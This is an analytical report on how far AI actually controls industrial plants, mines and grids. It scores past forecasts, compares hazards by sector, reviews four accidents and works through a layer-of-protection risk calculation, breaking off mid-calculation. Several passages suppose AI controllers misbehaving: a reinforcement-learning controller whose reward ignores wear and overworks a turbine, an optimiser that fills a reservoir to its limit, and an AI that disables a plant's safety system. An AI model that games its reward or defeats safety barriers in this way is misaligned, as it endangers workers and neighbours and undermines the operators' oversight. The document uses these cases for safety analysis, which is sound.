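Even after this growth, driverless equipment makes up only an estimated 4.2% of all trucks, surface drills and underground loaders in mining, according to Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*. The share is well over 10% for haul trucks in Australia. Almost 300 mines have some autonomous, autonomous-ready or remote-controlled machines, but Mining Technology reports that ten of those mines own 30% of the machines. A mining executive could therefore have been right to predict that AI would control some of the company's trucks, but would have been badly wrong to predict the same for most of the industry's trucks.

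### Where people still decide

Operators still approve the software's suggestions in Siemens' "autonomous zones" of the electricity grid, so the zones don't count as autonomous control. The zones are city districts or campuses with their own solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. On a sunny day without wind, the software might propose charging more electric cars to avoid wasting solar power.

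Many local grids also lack the measurements a controller would need. Sabine Erlinghagen, who runs Siemens' grid software business, said that at low voltage "there is often no visibility, no mapping, and hardly any active management". Giving AI control of such a grid would be like having it control the stirred-tank reactor's cooling without a thermometer.

Independent analysts report similar findings across the industry. In *Market Insight*, a summary from the research firm Verdantix, Aguirre and Skinner write that utilities are quickly adopting AI for forecasting, planning and monitoring equipment. They find little real-time autonomous control, which they attribute to security, regulatory and operational risks. Utilities also want AI to strengthen their operators' control rather than replace it. If so, better software alone won't make grids autonomous.

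Some chemical companies have made the same choice. In November 2026 Evonik described an AI system at its subsidiary Oxeno's plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The system can recommend within seconds an efficient way to run the plant, but the operator makes the decision.

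The system reduced steam consumption per unit of product by about 6% in its first uses, and the team hopes for savings of 9% to 18%. Yokkaichi's 40% saving under autonomous control covers only the steam for one task, so it can't be compared directly with Evonik's 6%. Evonik still gained from AI that only gives advice, which weakens the case for taking the extra risk of giving AI control.

Rob McGreevy, chief product officer of AVEVA, a software company that sells industrial AI, predicts that AI will work mostly in an advisory role for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, very repetitive tasks. He made the prediction in MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an article that AVEVA paid for. A vendor has good commercial reasons to predict more autonomy, so his caution deserves some weight.

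The same article cites a 2026 survey by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, an American industry group, in which 40% of manufacturers expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030. If AI had been controlling something valuable at half of manufacturers by 2024, more than 40% should have expected at least some autonomy by 2030. Respondents may have taken "factory autonomy" to mean more than one AI-controlled machine, but the result still casts doubt on whether the 2019 forecast came true.

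### Scoring the forecasts

The table gives a verdict on each forecast of autonomy or AI control.

| Forecast | Share who expected it | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens: AI controls some of the organisation's high-value assets | 54% | September 2024 | Came true at some companies, probably far fewer than half |
| Siemens: AI controls machines that could injure or kill | 44% | September 2024 | Came true at some companies, probably far fewer than 44% |
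| Yokogawa: full autonomy | 19% | 2023 | Wrong |
| Yokogawa: full autonomy | 64% | 2030 | Not yet due, very unlikely |
| TCS: AI agents manage 11–50% of routine production decisions | 74% | 2028 | Not yet due, and hard to score without a definition of a decision |
| Schneider Electric: average autonomy of 4.02 out of 5 | Not applicable | 2030 | Not yet due, and companies will be marking their own work |

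#### The 54% and the 44%

The verdicts on Siemens' forecasts are inferences, because nobody outside Siemens and Longitude can check what happened at the respondents' companies. The best evidence against the 54% is that companies were still announcing successful cases as world firsts, which they don't usually do with something half of their industry is doing. In March 2023 Yokogawa, relying on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics, called the Yokkaichi column the world's first case of a plant formally adopting reinforcement learning for direct control. In May 2024, four months before the deadline, ENEOS described its crude unit as another world first.

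This argument has limits. Yokogawa's claim covers only reinforcement learning, and ENEOS's covers only one kind of unit. Other companies may have handed over control without announcing it, since a company that saves steam has little reason to explain its method to competitors. The true number of cases is certainly higher than the number of press releases, but it would have to be enormously higher to reach half of all companies with revenue above $100 million.

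A more serious objection is that executives may have counted as AI the predictive controllers their plants already had in 2019. The forecast could then be correct, but it would not be evidence of change. If AI means only programs that learn from data, 54% looks much too high.

Driverless trucks are the clearest support for the 44% who expected AI to control dangerous machines. But hardly anyone in Siemens' sample worked in mining, so success in mines is very weak evidence about the other respondents. The refinery and chemical units also count, because they handle flammable liquids and could kill people if control failed badly enough, but there are too few of them to bring the total anywhere near 44%.

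Conclusions about the energy sector are more tentative. Evidence from grids suggests that little had changed by 2024, but it can't establish whether the energy executives Siemens surveyed were right. Most of them worked for power generators, and using AI to adjust a turbine or a boiler poses different problems from using it to reroute power through a city.

#### Yokogawa's 19% and 64%

Yokogawa's 2020 forecast for 2023 is much easier to check. It referred to level 5, which means operation without people. In March 2023 Yokogawa was presenting AI control of a single column as a world first, and people were still watching that column and could switch the AI off. It is not credible that nearly a fifth of process companies had gone far beyond this by then. If the respondents meant a lesser degree of automation, as the 2021 survey suggests, they might have been right.

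The same comparison casts doubt on how companies rate themselves today. In Schneider's 2026 survey, companies rated close to a third of operations in energy and chemicals as already fully autonomous. Yet that June, Hasan Karam, chief operating officer of Borouge International, described the Abu Dhabi project as "the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations". The two claims can't both be true if "autonomous" means the same thing in each. Karam's is also doubtful because ENEOS had been running a petrochemical unit with AI since January 2023. A description of which valves the AI moves and who can stop it would be more informative than these labels.

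Full autonomy at 64% of companies by 2030 would require a very sharp acceleration. At Yokkaichi, a controller for two valves was formally adopted two years and seven months after the project began. Part of that time went on proving that the idea worked, and later projects should be quicker. The number of autonomous and autonomous-ready mine trucks nearly tripled in two years once the technology had become a standard product. But mine trucks all do much the same job, whereas a refinery contains many different units, and engineers would have to model and test most of them separately. ENEOS Materials also doesn't want AI where conventional control already works, so even an enthusiastic owner may leave most of a plant as it is.

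#### What nobody has counted

The process industries have no equivalent of GlobalData's truck count. Documented cases show that AI can control valuable equipment for years, but not what percentage of companies have given it control, because companies that haven't done so don't announce it. Surveys give percentages, but most combine control with prediction, inspection and office work. S&P's figure for fully autonomous projects comes closest, but it too covers every kind of AI.

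Failures are even harder to count. Almost every result from a process plant comes from the company that sold the controller or the company that bought it, and neither gains much by describing an abandoned trial. Energy companies told S&P that they had terminated many AI projects, and these probably include some unsuccessful attempts at control. Executives can learn from Yokkaichi what a good outcome looks like, but not how many companies tried something similar and went back to adjusting the valves by hand.

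## Why does the same control failure cost more in some sectors than in others?

A controller that lets something get too hot might spoil a batch of biscuits or set fire to a refinery. Siemens wrote in its report on the 2019 survey that a bad decision in industry can leave thousands of people without a train to work, cost millions of dollars when machinery overheats, turn a slight change in pressure into an environmental catastrophe, or kill people. This list doesn't explain why a slight change in pressure is catastrophic at one plant and goes unnoticed at another.

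Siemens suggested that the energy sector is cautious because of worker safety, expensive equipment and the need to keep the service running. These concerns can conflict. For example, stopping a turbine that has begun to vibrate protects the workers and the turbine but interrupts the service.

### What turns an error into an accident

Suppose an AI controller cuts a cooling flow from 20 to 17 cubic metres an hour when it should have kept the flow unchanged. Some rooms in an office building would get stuffy, but the same error in a stirred-tank reactor could cause a runaway reaction.

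A control error usually does damage by releasing energy already stored in the plant, in unreacted chemicals, pressurised gas or water behind a dam. Similarly, the quantity of toxic material on site limits how many people a leak can poison. Storing smaller quantities of dangerous material therefore limits the harm from any control failure, including failures that nobody has thought of.

How fast a fault grows matters only relative to the time needed to detect it, choose a remedy and carry it out. Suppose a reactor is 1 °C too hot, the excess doubles every ten minutes, and nothing can save the batch once it reaches 16 °C. If extra cooling takes 15 minutes to work, an operator who notices at 4 °C has five minutes to decide, and one who notices at 8 °C is already too late. If the excess instead grew by a steady 1 °C every ten minutes, the operator who noticed at 8 °C would have more than an hour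 to decide.

When in doubt, engineers usually stop the equipment. This works well for a stamping press, and for a train too, though it delays the passengers. Stopping the feed to a stirred tank is less effective because the material already inside can go on reacting. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops because it keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power. Shutting down a power grid causes a blackout, which is the accident its operators are trying to prevent.

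The harm also depends on who is nearby. An explosion caused by a faulty valve could injure many people beside a canteen but no one in an empty field. Failures in networks can also harm people far from the plant, because a power grid can spread a disturbance to its customers and a water main can carry contamination to household taps.

Finally, some kinds of damage are harder to undo than others. An owner can replace a burnt-out motor in days, but a polluted river may take years to recover, and a death is permanent.

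### Seven kinds of plant compared

The entries below are broad judgements about typical plants, and individual plants vary widely. For example, a small paint factory has little in common with a large chlorine works.

| Sector | Energy or toxic material held | Time for a fault to become dangerous | Is stopping safe? | Who is exposed? | Does harm spread through a network? | Can owners undo the damage? |
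|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and refining | Large amounts, often flammable or toxic | Minutes to hours, then seconds | Usually, but contents may keep reacting and restarting is hazardous | Workers; neighbours if a cloud escapes | Mostly to connected units | Equipment yes; pollution slowly |
| Power grids | Little | Seconds to minutes | No | Everyone who relies on electricity | Yes, very quickly | Power usually returns within hours or days |
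| Nuclear power | Very large, and radioactive | Seconds to hours | Only if cooling continues | Workers; possibly a whole region | Loss of output affects the grid | Contamination can last for decades |
| Hydroelectric power | Very large, as stored water | Seconds in a turbine; hours in a reservoir | Usually, if the water has somewhere to go | Workers; people downstream | Down the river and onto the grid | Slowly and at great cost |
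| Water supply | Some treatment chemicals | Usually hours | Briefly, while stored water lasts | Everyone who drinks it | Yes, through the pipes | Pipes yes; illness not always |
| Factory machinery | Usually little | A fraction of a second beside a moving machine | Usually | Workers within reach | Mainly through late deliveries | Equipment yes; injuries not always |
| Mining | Heavy vehicles, explosives, dams of liquid waste | Seconds for a truck; days or longer for a dam | Yes for trucks; not for underground ventilation | Miners; people living below a dam | Rarely | Trucks yes; a waste spill slowly |

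No sector is worst on every measure. A power grid can fail across a whole country, even though it stores very little energy. A stamping press can crush a hand but affects nobody outside the building.

Whether stopping is safe may matter most for AI, because it determines what a controller can do when it cannot interpret its situation. A driverless mine truck that gets lost can brake and wait for help, but a grid controller has no comparable way to stop safely. This may be one reason why mining companies have handed over so many trucks to autonomous control while grid operators still approve software's suggestions.

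None of the four accidents below involved modern AI. They are relevant because an AI controller would depend on the same sensors and barriers as the operators and conventional controls that failed.

### Texas City: a tower overfilled for three hours

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 52-metre-tall distillation tower after maintenance. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that they pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out was closed. The gauge showed the liquid level falling. Shortly after one o'clock it read 2.4 metres when the liquid stood at 48. A separate high-level alarm failed to go off, and the tower had no automatic device to prevent overfilling.

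The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, and its weight roughly tripled the pressure at the relief valves below. The valves opened for six minutes and discharged into a drum with an open stack, and liquid shot out of the top. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, most likely after an idling pickup truck backfired. A flare could have burned the vapour safely, and BP's engineers had proposed connecting one in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

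The 2005 explosions and fires at BP's refinery killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. They damaged houses over a kilometre away, and 43,000 people had to stay indoors. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some of which stood only 37 metres from the drum. If BP had put the trailers elsewhere, the same control failure might have destroyed a lot of equipment but killed nobody. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) reports that an industry standard now bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas.

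An AI controller that relied on the level gauge would have overfilled the tower, as the operators did. If it had compared the flow in with the flow out, it would have found three hours' worth of liquid unaccounted for. But a few lines of ordinary code could make the same comparison, and the operators might have spotted the imbalance if their display had shown it clearly.

Training a program on past start-ups could have made matters worse, because the program would have learned to classify an overfull tower as normal. The CSB compiled data on 19 past start-ups, which is very little to train on, and found that the liquid had risen too high in most of them.

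Automation could have removed one likely cause, the fatigue of operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. But it would not have supplied the missing flare or moved the trailers.

One of the CSB's 26 recommendations was still open in March 2025. It would require companies to review how organisational changes, including staff cuts, affect safety. Replacing operators with AI could be such a change.

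### Taum Sauk: one dam failed and another held

Taum Sauk, in Missouri, stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir and generates electricity when the water runs back down. The reservoir had no spillway to carry off excess water, so only the controls prevented overfilling. St. Louis Public Radio (2007) reported that the plant had no staff on site on the night of 13 December 2005. Its regulators had decided four decades earlier that it wasn't dangerous enough to need overnight staff. Operators ran the pumps from another site.

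Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, explained the failure for the federal energy regulator, FERC. Sensors inside plastic pipes measured the water level. The owner, AmerenUE, had lined the reservoir in 2004 to reduce leaks and had not anchored the pipes firmly, because the bolts would have pierced the lining. The pumped water shifted the pipes, which raised the sensors and made them read low. When the last pump stopped at 5:15 on the morning of the breach, the display showed the water a metre below the lowest part of the wall, although it was already flowing over.

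Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but the software acted only if both stayed wet for a minute. The upper probe hung about 20 centimetres above the lowest part of the wall, which had settled unevenly over the years, so the water could hardly reach that probe without first going over the dam.

The dam gave way and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. It held some 5.4 million cubic metres of water, roughly 240 metres above the lower reservoir, so the energy stored was about:

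5.4 × 10⁹ kg × 9.8 m/s² × 240 m ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ joules ≈ 3,500 megawatt-hours

At its full output of 450 megawatts, the plant would have taken nearly eight hours to release that much.

The flood injured a family of five and devastated a state park. AmerenUE's parent company, Ameren, agreed to pay Missouri $180 million in cash and property, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2008). The Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Taum Sauk P-2277* also reports a $15 million fine from FERC and major damage to the river below. Nobody died, but the water went through a campground and could have killed many people on a summer night.

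Pumps also overfilled the reservoir at Cabin Creek in Colorado, whose dam dates from about the same time as Taum Sauk's and had no spillway either. Water went over the top, but the dam survived the same control failure that ruined Taum Sauk's. Hendron and colleagues attribute this largely to Cabin Creek's clean, compacted rock and gentler slope. Forty years before the failure, the builders of Taum Sauk had dumped most of their rock loosely, with a lot of sand and finer material in it. AmerenUE also routinely stored water against the thin wall on top of the dam, whereas Cabin Creek's normal maximum water level was nearly two metres below the top of the rock.

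An AI monitor could have detected the faulty readings, but it would have alerted AmerenUE to a problem the company already knew about. On the day before the breach, another pressure gauge, in the power plant, put the water 1.3 metres higher than the reservoir's own sensors did. Staff had already seen the water within ten centimetres of the top of the wall in late September. They added a small correction to the readings and later lowered the shut-off level by about 60 centimetres, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", as one of them wrote, but the company did not properly repair the problem.

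An AI optimiser might have increased the danger. Each extra centimetre of water generates more electricity to sell, so an optimiser that relied on the readings could well have filled the reservoir to the permitted limit whenever prices justified it.

### Sayano-Shushenskaya: a turbine that kept running

Sayano-Shushenskaya, in Siberia, was Russia's largest hydroelectric plant. On 16 August 2009, a fire at another plant left it to handle that plant's share of the changes in demand. Water Power Magazine reports that the Siberian plant's output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 megawatts overnight. Unit 2 took the largest swings because a new automated load-sharing system used it as the lead unit.

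The next morning Unit 2 broke loose. A 1,500-ton section of it flew 14 metres into the air, according to the head of Russia's industrial safety agency (Claims Journal, 2009). Water flooded the turbine hall and killed 75 people. A summary hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, lists nine of the ten turbines as damaged or destroyed. The region lost all 6,400 megawatts of the plant's capacity, which caused widespread power cuts.

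The agency concluded that heavy vibration, together with poor maintenance and inspection, had worn out the studs that held the turbine's cover in place. The Investigative Committee of Russia gives the vibration at one bearing as 840 microns, more than five times the permitted 160. Exceeding that limit did not stop the turbine. The committee also accuses monitoring staff of deliberately overrating the unit so that it could stay in service.

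This accident is the closest parallel to AI control, because an automated system assigned the hardest work to one turbine. The studs had been weakening since long before that night, so this doesn't make the system the cause. But a reinforcement-learning controller could produce the same pattern if its reward measured how closely output followed demand and ignored wear. It would keep giving the hardest work to the most responsive turbine, and its score would stay high until the studs broke.

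AI that only predicted breakdowns would probably have made little difference, because people were already ignoring a measurement at five times the limit. An automatic shutdown at a fixed vibration level, which doesn't require AI, might have saved the plant.

### Spain and Portugal: a grid lost in 90 seconds

At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, generators in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. About 90 seconds later, mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, together about five times what Siberia lost when the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant failed. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

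An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found no single cause for the blackout. Power had been oscillating across the network. Operators and generators controlled voltage unevenly and had gaps in their control of reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that supports voltage instead of doing useful work. As generators cut their output or disconnected, the voltage rose quickly, which led others to disconnect. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report in Euronews that the panel pointed to the system's inability to control high voltage, though the blackout had raised doubts about Spain's heavy use of renewable energy.

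A generator that disconnects when the voltage is too high protects itself from damage, much as a reactor's safety system would. But each shutdown made the problem worse for the grid as a whole, which lacked enough voltage control in the right places to break the cycle.

The harm also differed from that of an explosion. A blackout can stop lifts, traffic signals, pumps and home medical equipment, so the losses are spread in small amounts across millions of customers and are hard to add up. But most of the equipment survives, and most customers can carry on as before once the power is back.

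Of the four accidents, this one is the strongest case for automation, because operators can't discuss and approve a series of changes in 90 seconds. Michael Weinhold, chief technology officer of Siemens's infrastructure business, argued in the company's report on the 2019 survey that AI trained on hundreds of simulated emergencies could quickly find the right countermeasures. Speed would depend on the type of AI, since the slowest language models in the acetone tests would not have answered before the blackout.

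Knowing which emergencies to simulate is the harder problem. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind, so a set compiled in 2024 might well have left it out. The panel also concluded that existing technology is enough to carry out its recommendations, which include better monitoring and closer coordination between companies. These measures don't require an AI controller, though they would help one too.

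### The short record of AI control

We have to rely on accidents like these because AI controllers have such a short operating record. The three AI-controlled units at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki have run for only about 11 years combined.

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for clean records. If nothing has gone wrong in n years, the true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n a year. At that rate, a clean record would be a piece of luck with a probability of about 5%. For 11 years, the limit is:

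3 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.27 accidents a year, or about one every four years

A refinery that exploded every four years would not stay open, so even a clean record over AI control's short history rules out only a very dangerous controller. It can't show whether AI is safer than operators or conventional control, which have been in use for much longer.

Engineers could learn a lot from less serious failures, but reports of them are unlikely to reach the public. After Texas City, the CSB reviewed over 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. Nobody investigates on that scale when a controller wastes steam for a week or shuts down a unit without good reason. Some of the most detailed accounts of AI mistakes come from simulations, such as the one of the language model whose approved changes emptied a vessel. Simulations show how a failure can develop, but not how often it would happen in a real plant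 or what it would cost.

Investigators may also find it harder to explain an accident if AI was in control. At Taum Sauk, Hendron and colleagues found that a programming error three months before the breach had disabled the backup shutdown for one of the two pumps, but that the error made no difference on the morning of the breach. They could establish both facts because engineers had written the shutdown logic and anyone with the right training could read it. A learned rule has no faulty line of code to find, so investigators would have to use the controller's inputs to reconstruct what it would have done, which they could do only if the owner had kept those inputs.

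### Did executives' expectations follow the danger?

In the 2019 survey, energy respondents were less likely than those in urban infrastructure to expect AI control of high-value assets, but caution about danger does not seem to be the main reason. Nearly half of the energy respondents expected AI to control machines that could injure or kill, a slightly larger share than among everyone else. That difference could easily be due to chance, but if danger were the main reason, the share should have been smaller.

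Energy respondents didn't single out safety as a barrier to AI either. They were more likely than respondents in manufacturing or infrastructure to call safety risks a barrier, but they also rated all ten other barriers in Siemens' report higher than infrastructure respondents did. The average gap between energy and infrastructure was 21 points, and the gap for safety was 19. The largest gaps were for departments that don't share information (30 points) and difficulty in showing that AI pays for itself (29). Energy companies seem to have found AI harder to adopt in general, so their higher rating for safety may not be a response to danger.

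Siemens also suggested that risk might explain why energy respondents expected less benefit from AI. By 2022, 62% of them expected a major or moderate benefit from automated responses to emergencies, eight points below the figure for all industries. For market and system forecasts, the gap was 19 points. A forecast can't injure anyone by itself, so danger is a poor explanation for the larger gap.

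Danger may still have influenced some of the answers, but the survey can't isolate its effect because each sector includes very different equipment. The power generation respondents in Siemens' survey included operators of hydroelectric, gas, wind, oil, coal, nuclear, biomass and solar plants. If a solar farm's controller fails, the owner loses some electricity, but the panels pose little danger. Comparing solar and wind operators with nuclear and hydroelectric ones would be a better test, but with only 96 respondents across eight technologies, most of the groups would have been too small to show anything.

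## How do injury, environmental and economic risks decide how much autonomy is acceptable?

Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the frequency of an accident by the harm it would do. A leaking pump that wastes $20,000 of product every year and an explosion that destroys a $200 million plant once in 10,000 years both cost $20,000 a year on average. A safety regulator wouldn't treat them as equal, because the explosion could also kill people.

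Companies and regulators judge injury, environmental damage and financial loss separately. They compare the risk of death with a fixed limit, sort environmental accidents into classes and set a limit for each, and weigh financial losses against expected gains. An AI controller can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Limits on the risk of death

The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its limits on tolerable risk in 2001. They appear in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* and apply to a person's risk of death in any one year:

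- A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it.
- A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups, and HSE doesn't usually ask for further precautions.
- Between those levels, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

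HSE has a separate limit for large accidents, which says that one killing 50 or more people should not be expected more than once in 5,000 years at any one site. This is a higher frequency than the limit for a member of the public, but it covers the whole site, and any particular neighbour might be out that day or survive. HSE based the figure on a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable. It warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of accident, such as a burst dam.

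The limits on individual risk don't depend on profit because the people who could die are often not the people who would gain. HSE reasons that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Weighing costs against benefits can't guarantee that protection, since a large enough benefit would justify any risk.

HSE says these limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999–2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. Most companies are in the middle region, where they have to keep reducing the risk until further measures are no longer reasonably practicable.

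That duty is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. HSE explains that the courts have held since at least 1949 that a company can refuse a practicable safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") decisions* gives inspectors rough thresholds. If the risk is near the bottom of the tolerable region, a company may refuse a measure that costs more than one or two times its benefit, but near the top the cost has to be at least ten times the benefit. *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance for Britain's environmental regulators, values preventing one death at about £1.8 million, so a company whose risk is near the top might have to spend up to £18 million for each death prevented.

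The instructions also tell inspectors not to accept an option that is much cheaper but gives less protection. A company with a safe conventional plant therefore can't justify a riskier AI controller just by showing that the new risk is still within the limit.

### Environmental classes and permits

Environmental damage is harder to measure on one scale because a dead river and a contaminated field have no common unit. The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), a joint group of British companies, trade unions and regulators, defines a major accident by how much harm it does and how long the harm lasts. CDOIF's *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments* counts the contamination of ten hectares of farmland as a major accident if nobody can grow crops there for two seasons. An interruption to drinking water counts if it lasts at least two hours and the number of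 people multiplied by the hours exceeds 1,000, as when 300 people are cut off for four hours.

CDOIF divides major accidents into four classes, from A, the least serious, to D. According to *All Measures Necessary*, a class C accident is intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 10,000 years and broadly acceptable if it is expected less often than once in a million years. The intolerable limit applies to the combined risk from everything on a site that could harm the same river or habitat. If 20 different failures could each cause a class C accident in one river, an equal share of the limit for each would be once in 200,000 years.

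Lesser harms also matter if they happen often. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, includes an older scale that covers harms as minor as bad smells and breaches of a site's emission permit. On that scale, a major breach that could lead to prosecution is unacceptable if it happens more than once in ten years, and a minor breach that does no harm is unacceptable if it happens more than about ten times a year. An AI controller that saved fuel by letting emissions drift slightly over the permitted level once a month would exceed the limit for minor breaches, even if the emissions did no harm.

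### What an owner can afford to lose

Britain has no national limits on financial risk, so owners can set their own. The simplest method is to compare the expected gain with the expected loss. If AI control earns an extra $1 million a year and an explosion would cost $200 million, the break-even frequency is:

$1 million ÷ $200 million = 0.005 explosions a year, or one every 200 years

An owner who considered only money would accept AI control if the chance of an explosion were below 1 in 200 a year. HSE's limit for risk to the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, is 50 times stricter.

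### A worked example on the reactor

To estimate how often an accident will happen, engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis. A demand is an event in which normal control fails and something else has to prevent the accident. The barriers that can do so, such as an alarm or a safety system, are called protection layers. The analyst estimates the number of demands a year and multiplies it by the probability that each layer fails when needed:

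accidents a year = demands a year × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

The following figures for the stirred-tank reactor are illustrative. Suppose a runaway reaction could cause an explosion that destroys the $200 million plant and kills anyone in the nearest house.

- The basic control system lets the reactor overheat once in ten years, which is 0.1 demands a year.
- An alarm with its own thermometer sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10.
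- The safety system fails to cut off the feed 1 time in 100.
- The relief valve, which opens by itself when the pressure gets too high, fails 1 time in 100.

The frequency of an explosion is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year, or once in a million years.

The figure of 0.1 is close to the lowest that an analyst may assume. According to the fuel storage guidance, the standard for safety systems doesn't allow analysts to assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, which is 0.09 over the 8,760 hours in a year. Even if the plant's record is better, they can't assume a lower rate unless the company designs and manages the control system to the same standard as a safety system.

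The owner could start from HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. Because the neighbour may also be exposed to other hazards, a common practice described in *All Measures Necessary* is to assume ten hazards and divide the limit by ten, which gives once in 100,000 years for this explosion. The conventional reactor's risk is a tenth of that.

Now suppose the owner installs an AI controller that causes one demand a year, and the operator can't be relied on to respond to the alarm because they no longer follow the process closely. The table shows the results when the AI can't access the safety system and when it has a connection that would let it disable the system.

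| | Conventional control | AI that can't reach the safety system | AI that can disable the safety system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands a year | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the operator fails | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the safety system fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance that the relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Explosion** | **Once in 1,000,000 years** | **Once in 10,000 years** | **Once in 100 years** |
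| Expected loss a year | $200 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Extra profit a year | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| Limit of once in 100,000 years | Met | Exceeded 10 times over | Exceeded 1,000 times over |

With the safety system out of the AI's reach, the owner gains $1 million a year for an expected loss of $20,000. On money alone this is an excellent investment, but it breaks the injury limit. If the AI can disable the safety system, the expected loss is twice the gain, so the investment fails on both counts. (The 1 in that column assumes the worst, that the AI disables the safety system whenever it causes a demand.)

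Expected loss can also mislead an owner. A company with an expected loss of $20,000 a year from explosions will probably go many years without one and may never have one, but a single explosion would cost $200 million at once. If the company is worth only $50 million, it would go bankrupt and other people would bear the other $150 million. Its own expected loss from the AI that can disable the safety system is then $500,000 a year, half of the gain, so the most dangerous arrangement in the table becomes profitable for it. A company with less to lose therefore has a stronger financial reason to take the risk, which is a good argument for limits that don't depend on the owner's finances.

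Shutdowns may cost the owner more than explosions. The safety system has to stop the reactor every year with the AI, compared with once in 100 years (0.1 × 0.1) under conventional control. If each shutdown costs $300,000 in lost production, the yearly loss from shutdowns is fifteen times the expected loss from explosions and almost a third of the extra profit.

The answer also depends on who lives nearby. If the plant were so remote that an explosion could harm only workers, the owner would start from HSE's 1 in 1,000 and arrive at a limit of once in 10,000 years. The AI that can't reach the safety system would then only just meet that limit. But the owner would still have to explain why it was not reasonably practicable to keep the protection the plant had before.

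#### Pollution from the same reactor

The environmental risk calculation includes fewer layers of protection than the injury calculation. A relief valve protects the neighbours by releasing a vessel's contents before it explodes, but the release may pollute a river unless the plant has a tank to catch it.

If the valve is left out of the calculation, the reactor would discharge its contents once in 10,000 years under conventional control, once in 100 years with the AI that can't reach the safety system, and every year with the AI that can disable it. On the older environmental scale, a release that affects half a mile of a watercourse is unacceptable if it happens more than once in 100 years. The AI that can't reach the safety system would be at that limit. If the release caused extensive loss of aquatic life, the limit would be once in 10,000 years, and the same AI would cause releases 100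 times as often as allowed. An owner who had checked only the risk of explosion could easily miss the environmental risk.

### Getting back within the limit

If the AI can disable the safety system, the owner has to cut that connection first, because a more reliable safety system would not help while the AI could still switch it off. The owner then has several ways to make up the remaining factor of ten.

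| Arrangement | Demands × safety system × relief valve | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Operator approves every change and stops nine dangerous ones in ten | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years |
| Fixed limits on set points stop nine dangerous changes in ten | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years |
| Safety system fails only 1 time in 1,000 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years |
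| Fixed limits and the stronger safety system | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

Having an operator approve each change adds less protection if the same person must respond to the alarm when a bad change gets through, because someone who has just misjudged the reactor may well misjudge the alarm too. HSL (2016), HSE's laboratory, counts an operator's actions as part of the basic control system, and the fuel storage guidance warns against relying on the same person again after a mistake. The table therefore counts the operator's approval and alarm response as one layer of protection.

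Fixed limits, such as a minimum cooling flow, can give the same protection without anyone having to approve each change. The AI must not be able to alter them, and they must stop any changes that would cause a runaway, including a series of small ones. If the limits run on the ordinary control system, the analyst can claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk under the fuel storage guidance, however well they work. The limits may also reduce profit, but if they cut the AI's gain from $1 million to $700,000, the owner would still have a good investment that met the injury limit.

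Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that a safety system that fails only 1 time in 1,000 is hard to achieve. (LOPA is layer-of-protection analysis, which Bridges and Dowell helped to invent.) They object that the usual reliability calculation covers only the instruments. It leaves out the technician who switches the system off for maintenance and forgets to switch it back on, or who calibrates all the sensors wrongly in the same way. Including such mistakes can move a system from a very high rating to the lowest one.

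The combination in the last row restores the original margin. Whether the owner has to go that far depends on the cost. Suppose that the stronger safety system is already in place, that an explosion would kill five people, and that the plant will run for another 20 years. Adding the fixed limits would then prevent:

(0.00001 − 0.000001) explosions a year × 5 deaths × 20 years = 0.0009 deaths

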